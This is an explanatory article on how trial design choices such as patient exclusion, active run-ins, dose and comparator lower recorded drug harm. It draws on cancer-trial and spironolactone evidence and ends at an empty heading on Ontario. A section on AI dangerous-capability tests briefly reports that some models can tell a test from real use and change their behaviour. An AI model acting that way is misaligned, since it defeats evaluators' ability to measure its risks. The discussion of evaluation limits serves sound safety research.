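# Trial design choices that lower observed harm rates, from patient exclusion to run-in periods

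## How a drug trial counts harm and how its design changes the count

In a randomised controlled trial, investigators assign people by chance to a drug or to some other treatment, follow both groups for the same length of time and compare what happens to them. Regulators rely on these trials to decide whether to approve a drug, and doctors to decide whether to prescribe it. Both need to know how much harm the drug does as well as whether it works.

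The harm a trial records depends on the drug and on design choices made before the trial begins: who may enter, who leaves before the comparison starts, how large the dose is, and what the control group takes. Any of these choices can lower the recorded harm without anyone hiding or miscounting anything. The lower figure is sometimes misleading, but it is the right one when doctors will use the drug just as the investigators did.

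### One patient's path through a trial

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has high blood pressure and her hospital is testing a new drug for it. The staff follow a protocol, the written plan that sets out the trial's aims, design and statistics. A sponsor, often the drug's manufacturer, is responsible for the trial and arranges its funding.

Much of the selection of patients happens before anyone checks them against a trial's entry criteria. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, notes that hospital clinics manage fewer than 10% of people with high blood pressure, though most trials of drugs for it take place there. In his example, only one of the hospital's ten relevant doctors takes part, and that doctor mainly sees young patients whose disease resists treatment. Trial reports rarely mention this selection.

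Staff then screen her against the eligibility criteria, the written rules on who may enter the trial, which typically cover age, other illnesses and other medicines. These rules can exclude most candidates. Rothwell cites a review of 41 US National Institutes of Health trials with an average exclusion rate of 73%.

Some trials include a run-in period, a stage before randomisation after which the investigators drop some participants. Davies, Vrijens and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence*, put the share of randomised trials with a run-in at about 5%. In a placebo run-in, participants take dummy pills, mostly so that staff can check whether they take them. In an active run-in, they take the study drug itself, and someone who faints in the second week may leave the trial before randomisation. The faint is then not counted in either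 treatment group, and the published report may omit it. CONSORT, the standard checklist for trial reports, does not mention run-ins, as Davies and colleagues note. *Run-in periods and treatment outcomes in asthma trials*, a review, recommends that investigators start reporting adverse events that occur before randomisation.

If the patient stays in the trial, she is randomly assigned to the new drug or a comparator, which may be a placebo, another drug or usual care. Randomisation makes the groups alike in both measured and unmeasured traits, apart from chance differences. In a double-blind trial, neither she nor the staff know which treatment she is getting.

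Once she has been randomised, the investigators may not leave her out of the analysis for failing to take her pills reliably. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) accepts selecting reliable pill-takers before randomisation but not afterwards. People who skip pills are not a random sample, and those who take even a placebo faithfully tend to have different outcomes from those who do not. The investigators can therefore remove her in week three, before randomisation, without biasing the comparison, but not in week five. Much of the appeal of run-ins is that they allow this earlier removal.

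A participant starts on a fixed dose, or staff raise the dose step by step, and at each visit they record what has gone wrong since the last one. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose guideline on good clinical practice sets common rules for trials, defines an adverse event as any unfavourable medical occurrence in a participant who has received the product, whether or not the product caused it, so even a broken wrist counts. A serious adverse event is one that kills, threatens life, disables, causes a birth defect, or causes or prolongs a hospital stay. Because the definition ignores cause, a raw count of events on the drug means little without a control group, which shows how many would have happened anyway.

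### Internal and external validity

A trial has internal validity when its comparison is right for the people randomised, and external validity when the result also holds for the people who will use the drug. Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea (1998), in *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials*, explain how a trial with a run-in can have the first without the second. Dropping people before randomisation leaves groups that still differ only by chance, so the comparison stays sound. But an active run-in that removes people with side effects lowers the rate of side effects observed in the trial.

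They regard this as a different problem from ordinary exclusion. A doctor can see that a patient is 85 or has failing kidneys, and can judge how closely she resembles the people in the trial, but can't see how she would have tolerated three weeks on a drug she has not yet taken.

Rothwell expects most trials to record lower risks than routine practice, because investigators select patients stringently, monitor them closely and work in specialist centres. But he adds that early trials of a new treatment often enrol very severely ill patients, and can therefore overstate its risks.

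### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people will use a new drug for a year. Of these, 700 are ordinary patients, 200 are frail and 100 are intolerant of the drug, meaning it harms them far more often than it harms others. The table shows how many people in each group would have a serious adverse event during the year. All the figures are made up.

| Future users | Number | Events without the drug | Events on the full dose |
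|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 35 (5%) | 70 (10%) |
| Frail | 200 | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Intolerant | 100 | 5 (5%) | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 180 (18%) |

The drug causes 120 extra events. The absolute risk difference, one rate minus the other, is 12 percentage points. The relative risk, one rate divided by the other, is 3. A trial that enrolled a fair sample of these people, gave them the full dose and used a placebo would produce those figures, apart from chance variation.

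We can change one design choice at a time and keep everything else the same. For the dose, we assume that half as much drug causes half as much extra harm.

| Design | Rate on the drug | Rate in the control group | Risk difference (points) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, full dose, placebo | 18% | 6% | 12 | 3.0 |
| Frail people excluded | 15% | 5% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Intolerant people dropped in an active run-in | 14.4% | 6.1% | 8.3 | 2.4 |
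| Dose halved | 12% | 6% | 6 | 2.0 |
| Placebo replaced by an equally harmful drug | 18% | 18% | 0 | 1.0 |

Excluding frail people from a trial lowers the absolute event rates but does not change the relative risk, provided the drug multiplies risk equally in frail and other patients. Frail people have more events with or without the drug, so excluding them lowers the rate in both groups. The FDA makes the same point about benefit. A fall in mortality from 10% to 5% is the same relative effect as a fall from 1% to 0.5%, but the absolute reductions are 5 and 0.5 percentage points. If the drug multiplied risk more in frail people, so that half of those in the example had an event on it, the true relative risk for all 1,000 users would be 3.7, but a trial without frail people would still find 3.0.

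The active run-in changes both measures. Intolerant people make up a tenth of the users but suffer 45 of the 120 extra events, and without the drug they are no sicker than anyone else. Removing them therefore takes many events out of the drug group and hardly any out of the placebo group. Halving the dose also changes both measures, because it lowers the event rate in the drug group but not in the placebo group.

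Swapping the placebo for an equally harmful comparator leaves the reported rate on the drug at 18% but removes the difference between the two groups. A reader who looks only at the relative risk will see a drug that is no worse than the alternative. That is true, and it may be what a doctor choosing between the two drugs needs to know, but it doesn't help a patient decide whether to take either.

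Designers can combine all four choices. Excluding frail patients and those who cannot tolerate the drug leaves 700 ordinary patients, with serious event rates of 10% on the drug and 5% on placebo. Halving the dose lowers the drug group's rate to 7.5%. Replacing the placebo with a treatment that does as much harm as the half dose raises the control group's rate to 7.5%. The sponsor can accurately report that 7.5% of patients had a serious event on each treatment. If doctors then give the full dose to all 1,000 people, 18% will have a serious event.

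In real trials, a short run-in misses some intolerant people and drops others who would have been fine. Intolerance may also be correlated with how well the drug works in a person, and Pablos-Méndez and colleagues warn that removing patients for lack of response can then shift the rate of side effects in a direction that is hard to predict. Run-ins also do not lower recorded harm in every case. *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O'Donnell, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) matched cardiovascular trials with and without a run-in and found no significant average difference in the relative effect on adverse events. But an average over many drugs can hide a large shift for one of them, and a comparison of relative effects cannot detect a fall in absolute rates like the one from excluding frail patients.

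### Why investigators choose restrictive designs

The most obvious reason to exclude patients from a trial is to protect them. Nobody should give a drug to a person who is allergic to it to make a trial more representative, and a cautious investigator will hesitate to test an unproven drug on someone whom a side effect could easily kill. But protection does not explain most of the exclusions in the literature. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* cites an estimate by Van Spall and colleagues that 84.1% of trials published in leading general medical journals between 1994 and 2006 had poorly justified exclusion criteria.

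Investigators also want participants who will stay in the trial. The FDA lists it as a generally accepted practice to exclude people who are unlikely to tolerate the drug, are too ill to finish the treatment period or have trouble getting to the study site. A run-in also helps because it gives participants time to change their minds and staff time to check blood tests and medical records, as *Randomized controlled trials: who fails run-in?* notes.

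Much of this is meant to increase statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Participants who do not take the drug or do not respond to it dilute the average effect, and the number of people a trial needs grows with the square of that dilution. By the FDA's calculations, if only half the participants can benefit, the trial must be four times as large as one confined to people who can; if only a quarter can benefit, it must be 16 times as large. *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* defends its own trial's run-in on these grounds, saying that the loss of power without it would have been "catastrophic".

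Larger trials cost more, so the arguments from statistical power and from cost are nearly the same. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues accept this reasoning only up to a point. In their view, an efficient design estimates the right quantity with the smallest sample, so a design is not efficient if it produces a cheap estimate that doctors cannot apply to their patients. The FDA has a related concern about excluding elderly people, people with several illnesses and people on several medicines. It doubts that an illness makes the drug's effect harder to detect if the illness doesn't affect survival or the trial's other measurements, which removes much of the statistical case for excluding such patients.

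Choices of dose and comparator can also be justified. Raising a dose slowly spares people early reactions they could not tolerate, and a low dose is the right one to test if doctors will prescribe it. Using an active comparator (another working drug) avoids leaving sick people on a placebo, but the comparison must be fair. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) tells readers to consider whether a treatment that looks harder to tolerate was simply given at too high a dose.

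A selective design can even strengthen a finding of harm. Lais (2026), in *Run-in Periods*, argues that if a drug harms the people most likely to benefit from it, there is little justification for using it in anyone else. A trial of heart-rhythm drugs found such harm. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues argue from the same trial that what matters is how closely the people left after a run-in resemble the patients doctors will treat, not the mere presence of a run-in.

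### Tests of dangerous AI capabilities

Developers and outside researchers test AI models for harm too, and they face similar choices. A dangerous capability test checks whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm. Actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what its user intends and how its output is filtered.

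Testers must first decide whom they are worried about. *FUSE* assumes an adversary who has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory, and who can reach the model only through a company's commercial interface. A reassuring result for that person does not apply to a trained microbiologist, or to someone who downloads and retrains an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public). The average user matters less here than in a drug trial, because a single capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm.

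In AI testing, the closest equivalent to a drug's dose is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that lists further training on the task, better prompts, added tools and several AI agents working together, and that bases the amount of effort on the resources of the attackers in question. Testers who make less effort tend to get less out of the same model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore calls a developer's result a lower bound on capability. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given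 harmful capability.

An uplift study comes closest to a drug trial. Researchers assign people, usually at random, to attempt a task with or without AI help, then compare how the two groups do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the lack of a settled meaning for "uplift". The research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute reserves it for help with harmful tasks.

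The control group in these studies typically has the internet but no AI. McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, describe how control participants can get AI help anyway, since search engines now include AI output and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. If this help improves the control group's results, the measured uplift shrinks, much as the drug's measured harm shrank beside an equally harmful comparator. A study with only a few dozen people can also miss a real difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore forgoes formal hypothesis tests and argues for describing in detail how AI changes what people do at the bench. This approach suits researchers who want to learn how the help works, but it is less useful to a developer who has to decide whether to release a model.

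## Frail patients missing from cancer drug trials

Cancer drugs are toxic, and more than half of new cancers occur in people over 65, many of whom have other serious illnesses. If trials of these drugs mostly enrol fitter patients, they will record less harm than the drugs cause in ordinary use. In *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025) estimated that the serious harm a drug causes is 15% greater among the patients it is meant for than among those who enter its trials.

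They measured harm in the same way for everybody, from insurance claims, and then looked up which patients had joined a trial. They did not compare trial reports with hospital records, because trials define and report adverse events too inconsistently and rarely publish participants' other illnesses. The 15% is therefore a prediction about what trials miss and doesn't come from any trial's own safety results.

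### Separating the drug's harm from the disease's

The data come from 16 US cancer registries linked to claims on Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over. The registries record the type and stage of each cancer, and the claims record drugs, other illnesses and hospital stays. Abaluck and colleagues counted a hospital admission as a serious adverse event (SAE) if the main diagnosis was a recognised complication of cancer treatment, such as an infection, kidney injury or heart trouble. Just over half of these events were infections.

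People with cancer also catch pneumonia without chemotherapy, and their hospital admissions rise sharply around the time of diagnosis. To isolate the drug's effect, the researchers compared patients who started treatment at different times. Suppose two groups are diagnosed with the same cancer in January, and one starts a drug in April and the other in June. In April both groups are three months past diagnosis, but only one is taking the drug, so the difference in their admission rates that month estimates the drug's effect.

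The main analysis covers 24,002 patients who started treatment three to six months after diagnosis. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the months before treatment, allowing for cancer type and stage, age, predicted risk, the calendar month and the time since diagnosis. They used it to estimate how often treated patients would have gone into hospital without the drug, then subtracted that from the actual rate. Before treatment, just under 1% of patients had such an admission each month. In the month treatment began and the next two, the drug added 2.4 percentage points to that monthly rate (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 2.7), which the paper's abstract rounds to 2.

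This method fails if early and late starters were diverging before treatment. For instance, a doctor might delay chemotherapy until a patient recovers from an infection. Abaluck and colleagues found no significant divergence before treatment, and the estimate was also 2.4 points when they allowed for fixed differences between individual patients. When they added people who had waited up to 11 months, small differences appeared before treatment, but the estimate fell only to 2.2.

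A bigger reservation is that the researchers left out nearly three quarters of the patients who started a drug within about six months of diagnosis. These patients started before the third month, when the effects of the drug are too hard to separate from the effects of falling ill. Their predicted risk was similar to that of later starters, which is reassuring, but nobody has measured what the drugs did to them.

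### Who was at risk and who enrolled

To predict who would suffer a serious adverse event (SAE), the researchers used 21 other illnesses, the total number of illnesses, a frailty score, age and sex. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that add little. Each patient's risk score came from a model fitted without that patient's data, so their own hospital stay couldn't raise it. Chronic kidney disease and frailty were the strongest predictors.

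For each extra percentage point of predicted risk, the harm from the drug itself rose by about 0.47 points. So roughly half the difference in predicted risk between patients reflects how badly the drug affects them, and the rest reflects how likely they were to end up in hospital anyway.

Researchers identified trial participants from their Medicare claims, which since 2014 have had to include the trial's registration number when the care is trial-related. An oncologist read the public record of each trial with at least five such patients and noted which cancer, stage and line of treatment it was for. The researchers then compared 852 participants in 112 trials of drugs for breast, lung, pancreatic and kidney cancer with 157,074 non-participants who had the same kinds of disease. The participants were about three years younger, and fewer of them had heart failure (14% compared with 24%) or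 dementia (4% compared with 10%).

| Patient's predicted risk | SAE risk per month on treatment | Part added by the drug | Chance of being in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10th percentile) | 1.4% | 1.4 points | 0.8% |
| Middle (50th percentile) | 3.3% | 2.2 points | 0.6% |
| High (90th percentile) | 6.2% | 3.6 points | 0.2% |

A patient at the 90th percentile of frailty suffers more than 2.5 times as much added harm as a patient at the 10th percentile, and is a quarter as likely to be in a trial.

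Some of the frail patients missing from trials are people whom doctors do treat with cancer drugs. For advanced cancers, the researchers compared trial participants only with patients who were receiving drugs for cancer at that stage. A patient whose predicted risk was 2.5 points higher was 0.6 points less likely to be in a trial, when the average chance was only 1.1%. In proportion, this pattern was as strong as the one for early-stage cancers. The early-stage comparison is harder to interpret because it includes everyone with the disease, and many of those people would have surgery or radiotherapy and never take a drug. Some frail patients may be missing from those trials because no sensible doctor would give them the drug, in which case the trials are right to leave them out.

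### From skewed enrolment to a biased result

Abaluck and colleagues express the error in a trial's estimate of harm as a sum over groups of patients:

B = Σ (*r* − *p*) × *γ*

Here *r* is a group's share of the trial, *p* is its share of the people who will use the drug, and *γ* is the harm the drug does in that group. A negative total means the trial understates harm. The table gives an example with invented harm figures. Its high-risk shares come from the study, which found that the riskiest 30% of patients made up only 15% of enrollees.

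| Group | Share of users | Share of trial | Harm (points a month) | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | +0.225 |
| Medium risk | 40% | 40% | 2.5 | 0 |
| High risk | 30% | 15% | 3.5 | −0.525 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | −0.3 |

The true average harm among users is 2.5 points a month, but the trial's estimate is 2.2. Uneven enrolment biases the result only when the missing people react differently to the drug. If the drug did the same harm in every group, B would be zero however uneven the enrolment, because the surplus in one group would cancel the shortage in another. The researchers give the example of leaving out everyone whose surname starts with K, which would not bias the result.

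The averages in the real data match those in the example, at 2.2 points among enrollees and 2.5 in the target population. Before rounding, the difference is about a third of a point a month, or four points over a year, so the researchers estimate one extra hospital stay for every 25 patients per year of treatment. That annual figure holds only if the drug keeps doing harm at its initial rate. In the sample with longer follow-up, SAE rates started to fall three months after treatment began, perhaps partly because patients who were doing badly stopped taking the drug. The 15% is safer to quote, though it may well be too low for cancer trials as a whole, since everyone in the data was over 65 and trials also under-enrol the over-65s as a group.

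For a frail patient and her doctor, the 15% matters less than the gap between her risk and the average. At the 90th percentile the drug adds 3.6 points a month, nearly two thirds more than the 2.2 that a typical trial would find. Even a perfectly representative trial would report only 2.5. She needs a separate result for people like her, which requires a larger trial under present enrolment. Abaluck and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 350 high-risk participants to detect the harm in that group. To include that many, it would have to enrol 2,273 people at present, but only 1,133 if enrolment matched the population.

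### Serious adverse events in 483 other trials

Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events*, made a cruder but much broader comparison. It covered 483 drug trials, with 636,267 participants, for 21 conditions from asthma to type 2 diabetes, none of them cancers. For each trial, they estimated how many SAEs to expect if the participants had been ordinary patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. To do this, they counted deaths and urgent hospital admissions in the health records of 2.3 million people in Wales. They then divided the observed number of SAEs by the expected number.

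The median ratio across the 21 conditions was 0.60, the figure for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The ratio was 0.46 for type 2 diabetes and 0.27 for dementia, so people in the dementia trials had about a quarter of the serious events expected from the Welsh records. The ratio was below 1 for 18 conditions, and clearly so for 12 of them. It was above 1 for the other three, but their margins of error were too wide for this to mean much.

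The natural explanation is that trial participants have fewer other illnesses. Hanlon and colleagues had individual data for 125 trials, so they could count each participant's other conditions and adjust for them. The adjustment moved most of the ratios closer to 1 but left most of them below it, partly because the count is crude. The researchers had to infer illnesses from the medicines people took. A count also treats mild and severe disease alike, so two people with diabetes and arthritis get the same score even if one plays golf and the other cannot leave the house.

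Factors other than patient selection may explain part of the gap. Participants may get better care than other patients, and sponsors may under-report events. The Welsh comparison group also included people who could never have taken the drug in question. Hanlon and colleagues doubt that such factors alone could produce gaps this large. Many of the diabetes trials with ratios near 1 had sought out patients with kidney disease or a high risk of heart disease, as one would expect if selection causes most of the gap.

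Even so, a low SAE rate does not show that a trial understated the harm its drug caused. In the trials with individual data, SAE rates were about the same with and without the drug being tested, so most of the events would probably have happened anyway. Suppose that, with or without a drug, 10% of ordinary patients and 6% of trial participants have a serious event within six months. The trial's rate is 40% below the rate in ordinary patients, but its estimate that the drug causes no additional events is correct.

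Leaving out frail patients makes a trial understate a drug's harm only if the drug harms those patients more. Hanlon and colleagues tested whether the drugs' relative effect on SAEs grew with the number of other illnesses, and found that it did not (ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06). This is decent evidence against a general problem, but it comes only from people who were well enough to enter a trial despite their illnesses. It also concerns relative effects, so sicker people could still have a larger number of extra events.

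Hanlon and colleagues caution that the similarity between trial arms may not hold for toxic treatments such as chemotherapy, and Abaluck and colleagues found the extra harm in cancer drugs. Together, the two studies suggest that trials of most kinds of drug enrol unusually healthy people, and that how much this distorts the safety results depends on how toxic the drug is.

### Written rules and informal selection

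Some of these patients are missing because trial protocols exclude them. ACRP's *FDA Urges Industry to Broaden Clinical Trial Diversity Efforts* (2019) notes that people with weak kidneys are often excluded because investigators fear the drug will harm them more. If the investigators are right, leaving these patients out lowers the recorded harm. Kidney disease and frailty were the two best predictors of trouble that Abaluck and colleagues found.

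Cancer trials also restrict entry by performance status (a score for how well a patient manages everyday tasks), blood-test results and use of other medicines. AACR's *Broadening Clinical Trial Eligibility* notes that some bans on other medicines prevent dangerous interactions. But the average cancer patient takes five long-term medicines for other conditions, according to the FDA's *Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Criteria* (2026), and older patients are more likely to be taking several. A broad ban can therefore exclude older patients disproportionately, even in a trial with no age limit.

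Other patients meet every eligibility rule and still don't enrol. Companies run trials at a limited number of sites, doctors there decide whom to invite, and patients decide whether to accept. Hanlon and colleagues think investigators probably pass over people who seem likely to drop out or have complications, even where no rule excludes them. In the same group's 2021 study of high blood pressure trials, those that aimed to represent older people recorded more serious adverse events than the others, but still fewer than occurred in ordinary care.

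A rule that admits only patients with good performance status scores also depends on the judgement of the doctor who scores them. The FDA's draft on performance status, *Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Criteria* (2024), cites evidence that doctors give patients over 65 worse scores than younger patients who are just as active.

Abaluck and colleagues' 15% combines all of this. They matched patients to trials by cancer type, stage, tumour markers and line of treatment, and did not remove people whom a trial's other rules would have barred, so we cannot tell from their figure how much would change if sponsors deleted the written exclusions. By contrast, we can examine a specific rule in the case of the heart drug spironolactone, because its trial excluded the kind of patient the drug later harmed.

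Patients' own reluctance looks like a smaller factor, at least for cancer patients in general. According to FDA figures reported in The ASCO Post's *FDA Releases Final Guidances to Expand Participation in Cancer Clinical Trials*, fewer than 5% of cancer patients under treatment are in a trial, though more than 70% say they would be willing to join one. But saying yes in a survey is easier than travelling to a hospital every fortnight, and the frailest patients may well feel differently.

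### Intent or convenience

Drug companies have a financial reason to prefer robust participants, because side effects weigh heavily in the FDA's decisions and in doctors' choice of treatment. Abaluck and colleagues looked for evidence of this motive by comparing industry-sponsored trials with academic ones. Participants in the industry trials had an average predicted risk of a serious adverse event (SAE) of 3.1% a month, compared with 3.3% in the academic trials and 3.8% in the target population.

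The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. If commercial motives explained most of the selection, academic trials should look much more like the target population, but they close less than a third of the gap. Many of the academic trials also took money from drug companies, which could hide some of the industry's influence. With only 852 participants in total, chance could also account for some of the difference.

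The only direct testimony is an anecdote from a pharmaceutical executive, who told the researchers in private that companies' reluctance to enrol patients likely to develop complications mattered more than the choices of doctors or patients. The remark deserves some weight because it went against the executive's own interest. But a company may avoid frail patients because it wants its drug to look safe, because they drop out and make the results less clear, or because it does not want to hurt them.

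There is at least as much evidence that trials exclude frail patients out of habit and convenience as that sponsors want to hide harm. The FDA acknowledges that some eligibility criteria may have been copied from one trial to the next, which requires no motive. Doctors may also not want the extra monitoring that a frail participant needs. The pattern Abaluck and colleagues found would suit a sponsor that wanted to hide harm, but it would look much the same if no sponsor did, and they say their results cannot separate these explanations.

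Sponsors may worry that frail patients will make a drug look less effective, so in its 2024 draft the FDA invites them to discuss enrolling these patients but limiting the main analysis of effectiveness to fitter ones. This option could help show why sponsors exclude frail patients. If a sponsor still excluded them on those terms, the reason could not be fear of a weak efficacy result, which would leave cost, concern for the patients, and worry about the safety figures as possible reasons.

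### A proposal to regulate participants' risk

Abaluck and colleagues want regulators to supervise risk directly. Before a trial, the sponsor would state who is likely to use the drug if the FDA approves it. It would compare these likely users with its planned participants on average age, frailty and illnesses, use a risk model like the one in the study to estimate the bias B, and adjust recruitment to reduce it. When applying for approval, it would report the predicted risk in both groups. After approval, regulators would check who was taking the drug and could fine a sponsor whose forecast was wrong, because otherwise a sponsor could declare that its drug was for fit people.

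The measure's main advantage over current practice is that it tracks harm. US policy has focused on age, sex, race and ethnicity, but adjusting for age, sex and race weakened the link between risk and enrolment by only about a fifth, so a trial can match the population on every demographic measure and still consist of its healthiest members.

A weakness of the proposal is that changing who enrols changes the estimate of benefit as well as the estimate of harm, so correcting the harm estimate could bias the benefit estimate. Abaluck and colleagues define a drug's net effect in a group as α + δγ, where α is the effect on deaths (negative if the drug saves lives), γ is the harm, and δ is the weight of one SAE relative to one death. Suppose the trial's estimate of benefit starts out unbiased and its estimate of harm is off by B. Correcting the harm estimate then removes an error of size δB from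 the net effect but introduces one of size hB, where h measures how closely benefit and harm go together across patients. The correction is worthwhile if δ is larger than the size of h. The researchers put δ at 0.19, using surveys in which people rated hypothetical states of health, and the size of h at 0.05, so the correction would remove about three quarters of the error.

That result is less secure if trials currently understate benefit, because the two errors would partly offset each other and removing only one could make the net estimate worse. With δ at 0.19, the correction helps only if the bias in benefit is no more than about 12% of the bias in harm. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that trials overstate benefit if anything, because sponsors look for patients who will respond, but they have no direct evidence. To estimate h, they also assume that the drugs cut every patient's risk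 of dying from cancer by a fifth. If so, the patients most likely to die have the most to gain, and a trial that missed them would understate benefit.

High-risk patients also cost more to enrol and monitor, and they are more likely to drop out. A trial may be best able to detect a benefit if it deliberately over-represents people at high risk from the disease, even if that makes its estimate of side effects less representative. The researchers do not resolve either trade-off. A risk model built on past treatments may also misjudge new ones. The FDA noted in its 2024 draft that performance status may matter less for newer cancer drugs, whose side effects differ from those of conventional chemotherapy, and the same could be true of any score that regulators adopted.

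Participation may also endanger frail patients. The FDA expects that patients with poorer performance status may have more adverse events, and suggests enrolling them in small separate groups, a few at a time, with a rule for stopping early. This protects them better than open enrolment would. But a small group can reveal only large or common harms, and it would not provide the 350 high-risk participants in Abaluck and colleagues' calculation.

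### US policy in 2026

A December 2022 law requires companies to submit "diversity action plans" for their pivotal trials. The plans must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, according to RAPS's *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance*. They need not cover frailty or other illnesses. The requirement applies only to trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA finalises its guidance on the plans, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Delivers Long-Anticipated Guidance on Diversity Action Plans*.

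The agency published a draft in June 2024. AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials* reports that the agency took it off its website without a formal announcement after President Trump's executive order on diversity programmes. The legal deadline for a final version was June 26, 2025. None had been published by August 2026, so the law was in force but the duty had not begun, according to *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026) by the trial-recruitment company DecenTrialz.

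The FDA has moved closer to what Abaluck and colleagues recommend. Its *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), finalised that December, covers damaged organs, other illnesses, disability and extremes of weight as well as demographic traits. The agency tells sponsors not to exclude elderly patients, or those with several illnesses, automatically. In *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), the law firm King & Spalding expects ethics boards to have major concerns about recruiting higher-risk patients at specialist sites. It also criticises the FDA for not explaining how it will tell a real difference in safety between subgroups from a chance one. Telling them apart gets harder as trials include more kinds of patient without getting any larger.

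On July 27, 2026 the agency finalised three further documents for cancer trials, on performance status, blood-test limits and other medicines. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility*, reports that the one on performance status gained new material on how enrolling less fit patients affects drop-out and sample size, both of which worry sponsors. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Three Guidances to Broaden Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility* (2026) reports the agency's advice that the first human trials of a new type of drug should keep the conventional blood-test limits, and that later trials can relax them as experience builds up. All these documents are recommendations, and sponsors may use another approach if it meets the underlying law.

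## Spironolactone: harm among patients the trial had excluded

Spironolactone is an old, cheap drug for heart failure and high blood pressure. In a large 1999 trial, it prevented many deaths from severe heart failure, and the investigators saw very few cases of its most dangerous side effect, high blood potassium (hyperkalaemia). By 2001, hospital admissions for high potassium among older heart failure patients in Ontario had more than quadrupled.

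Some doctors prescribed spironolactone to people with poor kidney function or high potassium, whom the trial had excluded. Some also gave larger doses or did fewer blood tests than the trial had. Any of these could have caused the extra harm, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from treating patients the trial had excluded.

### The RALES trial

*The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (Pitt, Zannad, Remme and colleagues, 1999) reported the results of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES). The trial enrolled 1,663 people with severe heart failure, whose hearts pumped out no more than 35% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. Nearly all were already taking an ACE inhibitor, a standard heart failure drug. The investigators assigned 822 people to 25 mg of spironolactone a day and 841 to placebo.

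The trial stopped early, after an average of 24 months, because the benefit was already clear. In the placebo group 46% had died, compared with 35% on spironolactone (relative risk 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). Treatment prevented about one death for every nine people treated. Serious hyperkalaemia occurred in 10 people on placebo (1%) and 14 on spironolactone (2%), a difference that chance could easily explain, according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a review of problems in treating heart failure.

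The design of RALES helped keep participants' potassium down. According to Pfizer's prescribing information for Aldactone, its brand of spironolactone, the trial excluded anyone whose blood potassium was above 5.0 mmol per litre, and anyone whose creatinine was above 2.5 mg per decilitre or had recently risen by a quarter. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, so a high level is a sign of weak kidneys. The median participant had a creatinine of 1.2, so a doctor could follow the 2.5 limit and still treat people with much weaker kidneys than most of those in the trial.

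Doses were low, averaging 26 mg a day at the end of the study. Participants who could not tolerate 25 mg a day took that dose every other day, and investigators could raise the dose to 50 mg a day after eight weeks. Staff tested participants' blood every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that.

The published abstract describes serious hyperkalaemia as "minimal" in both groups but does not mention the trial's limits on creatinine and potassium. A doctor who read only the abstract would have learned that the drug was safe in this respect, but not which patients the investigators had excluded.

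### Why weak kidneys make the drug more dangerous

Aldosterone is a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to sodium and pass potassium into the urine. Spironolactone blocks it, so the body loses more sodium and keeps more potassium. ACE inhibitors reduce the amount of aldosterone the body makes, so they also raise potassium, and taking both drugs raises it further. Too much potassium disturbs the heart's electrical rhythm and can stop the heart.

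Spironolactone raised potassium only slightly in most RALES participants. After a month, average potassium was 4.54 mmol per litre on spironolactone and 4.28 on placebo. Impaired kidneys excrete less potassium, so blocking aldosterone can raise the level much further, and a patient who starts near the upper limit has little room for any rise. The review *Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in Chronic Kidney Disease* describes a later analysis of RALES that found a higher risk of hyperkalaemia in participants with impaired or worsening kidney function. The harm therefore depended on kidney function even among the patients RALES admitted, and excluding people with worse function would have lowered the recorded harm.

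*Spironolactone and renin-angiotensin system drugs in heart failure* (2016), a warning from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, describes a patient with heart failure, diabetes and chronic kidney failure who was taking spironolactone among other medicines. A doctor added a low dose of an ACE inhibitor for blood pressure. A few days later the patient went into hospital with severe hyperkalaemia and failing kidneys, and died.

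### Ontario after the trial

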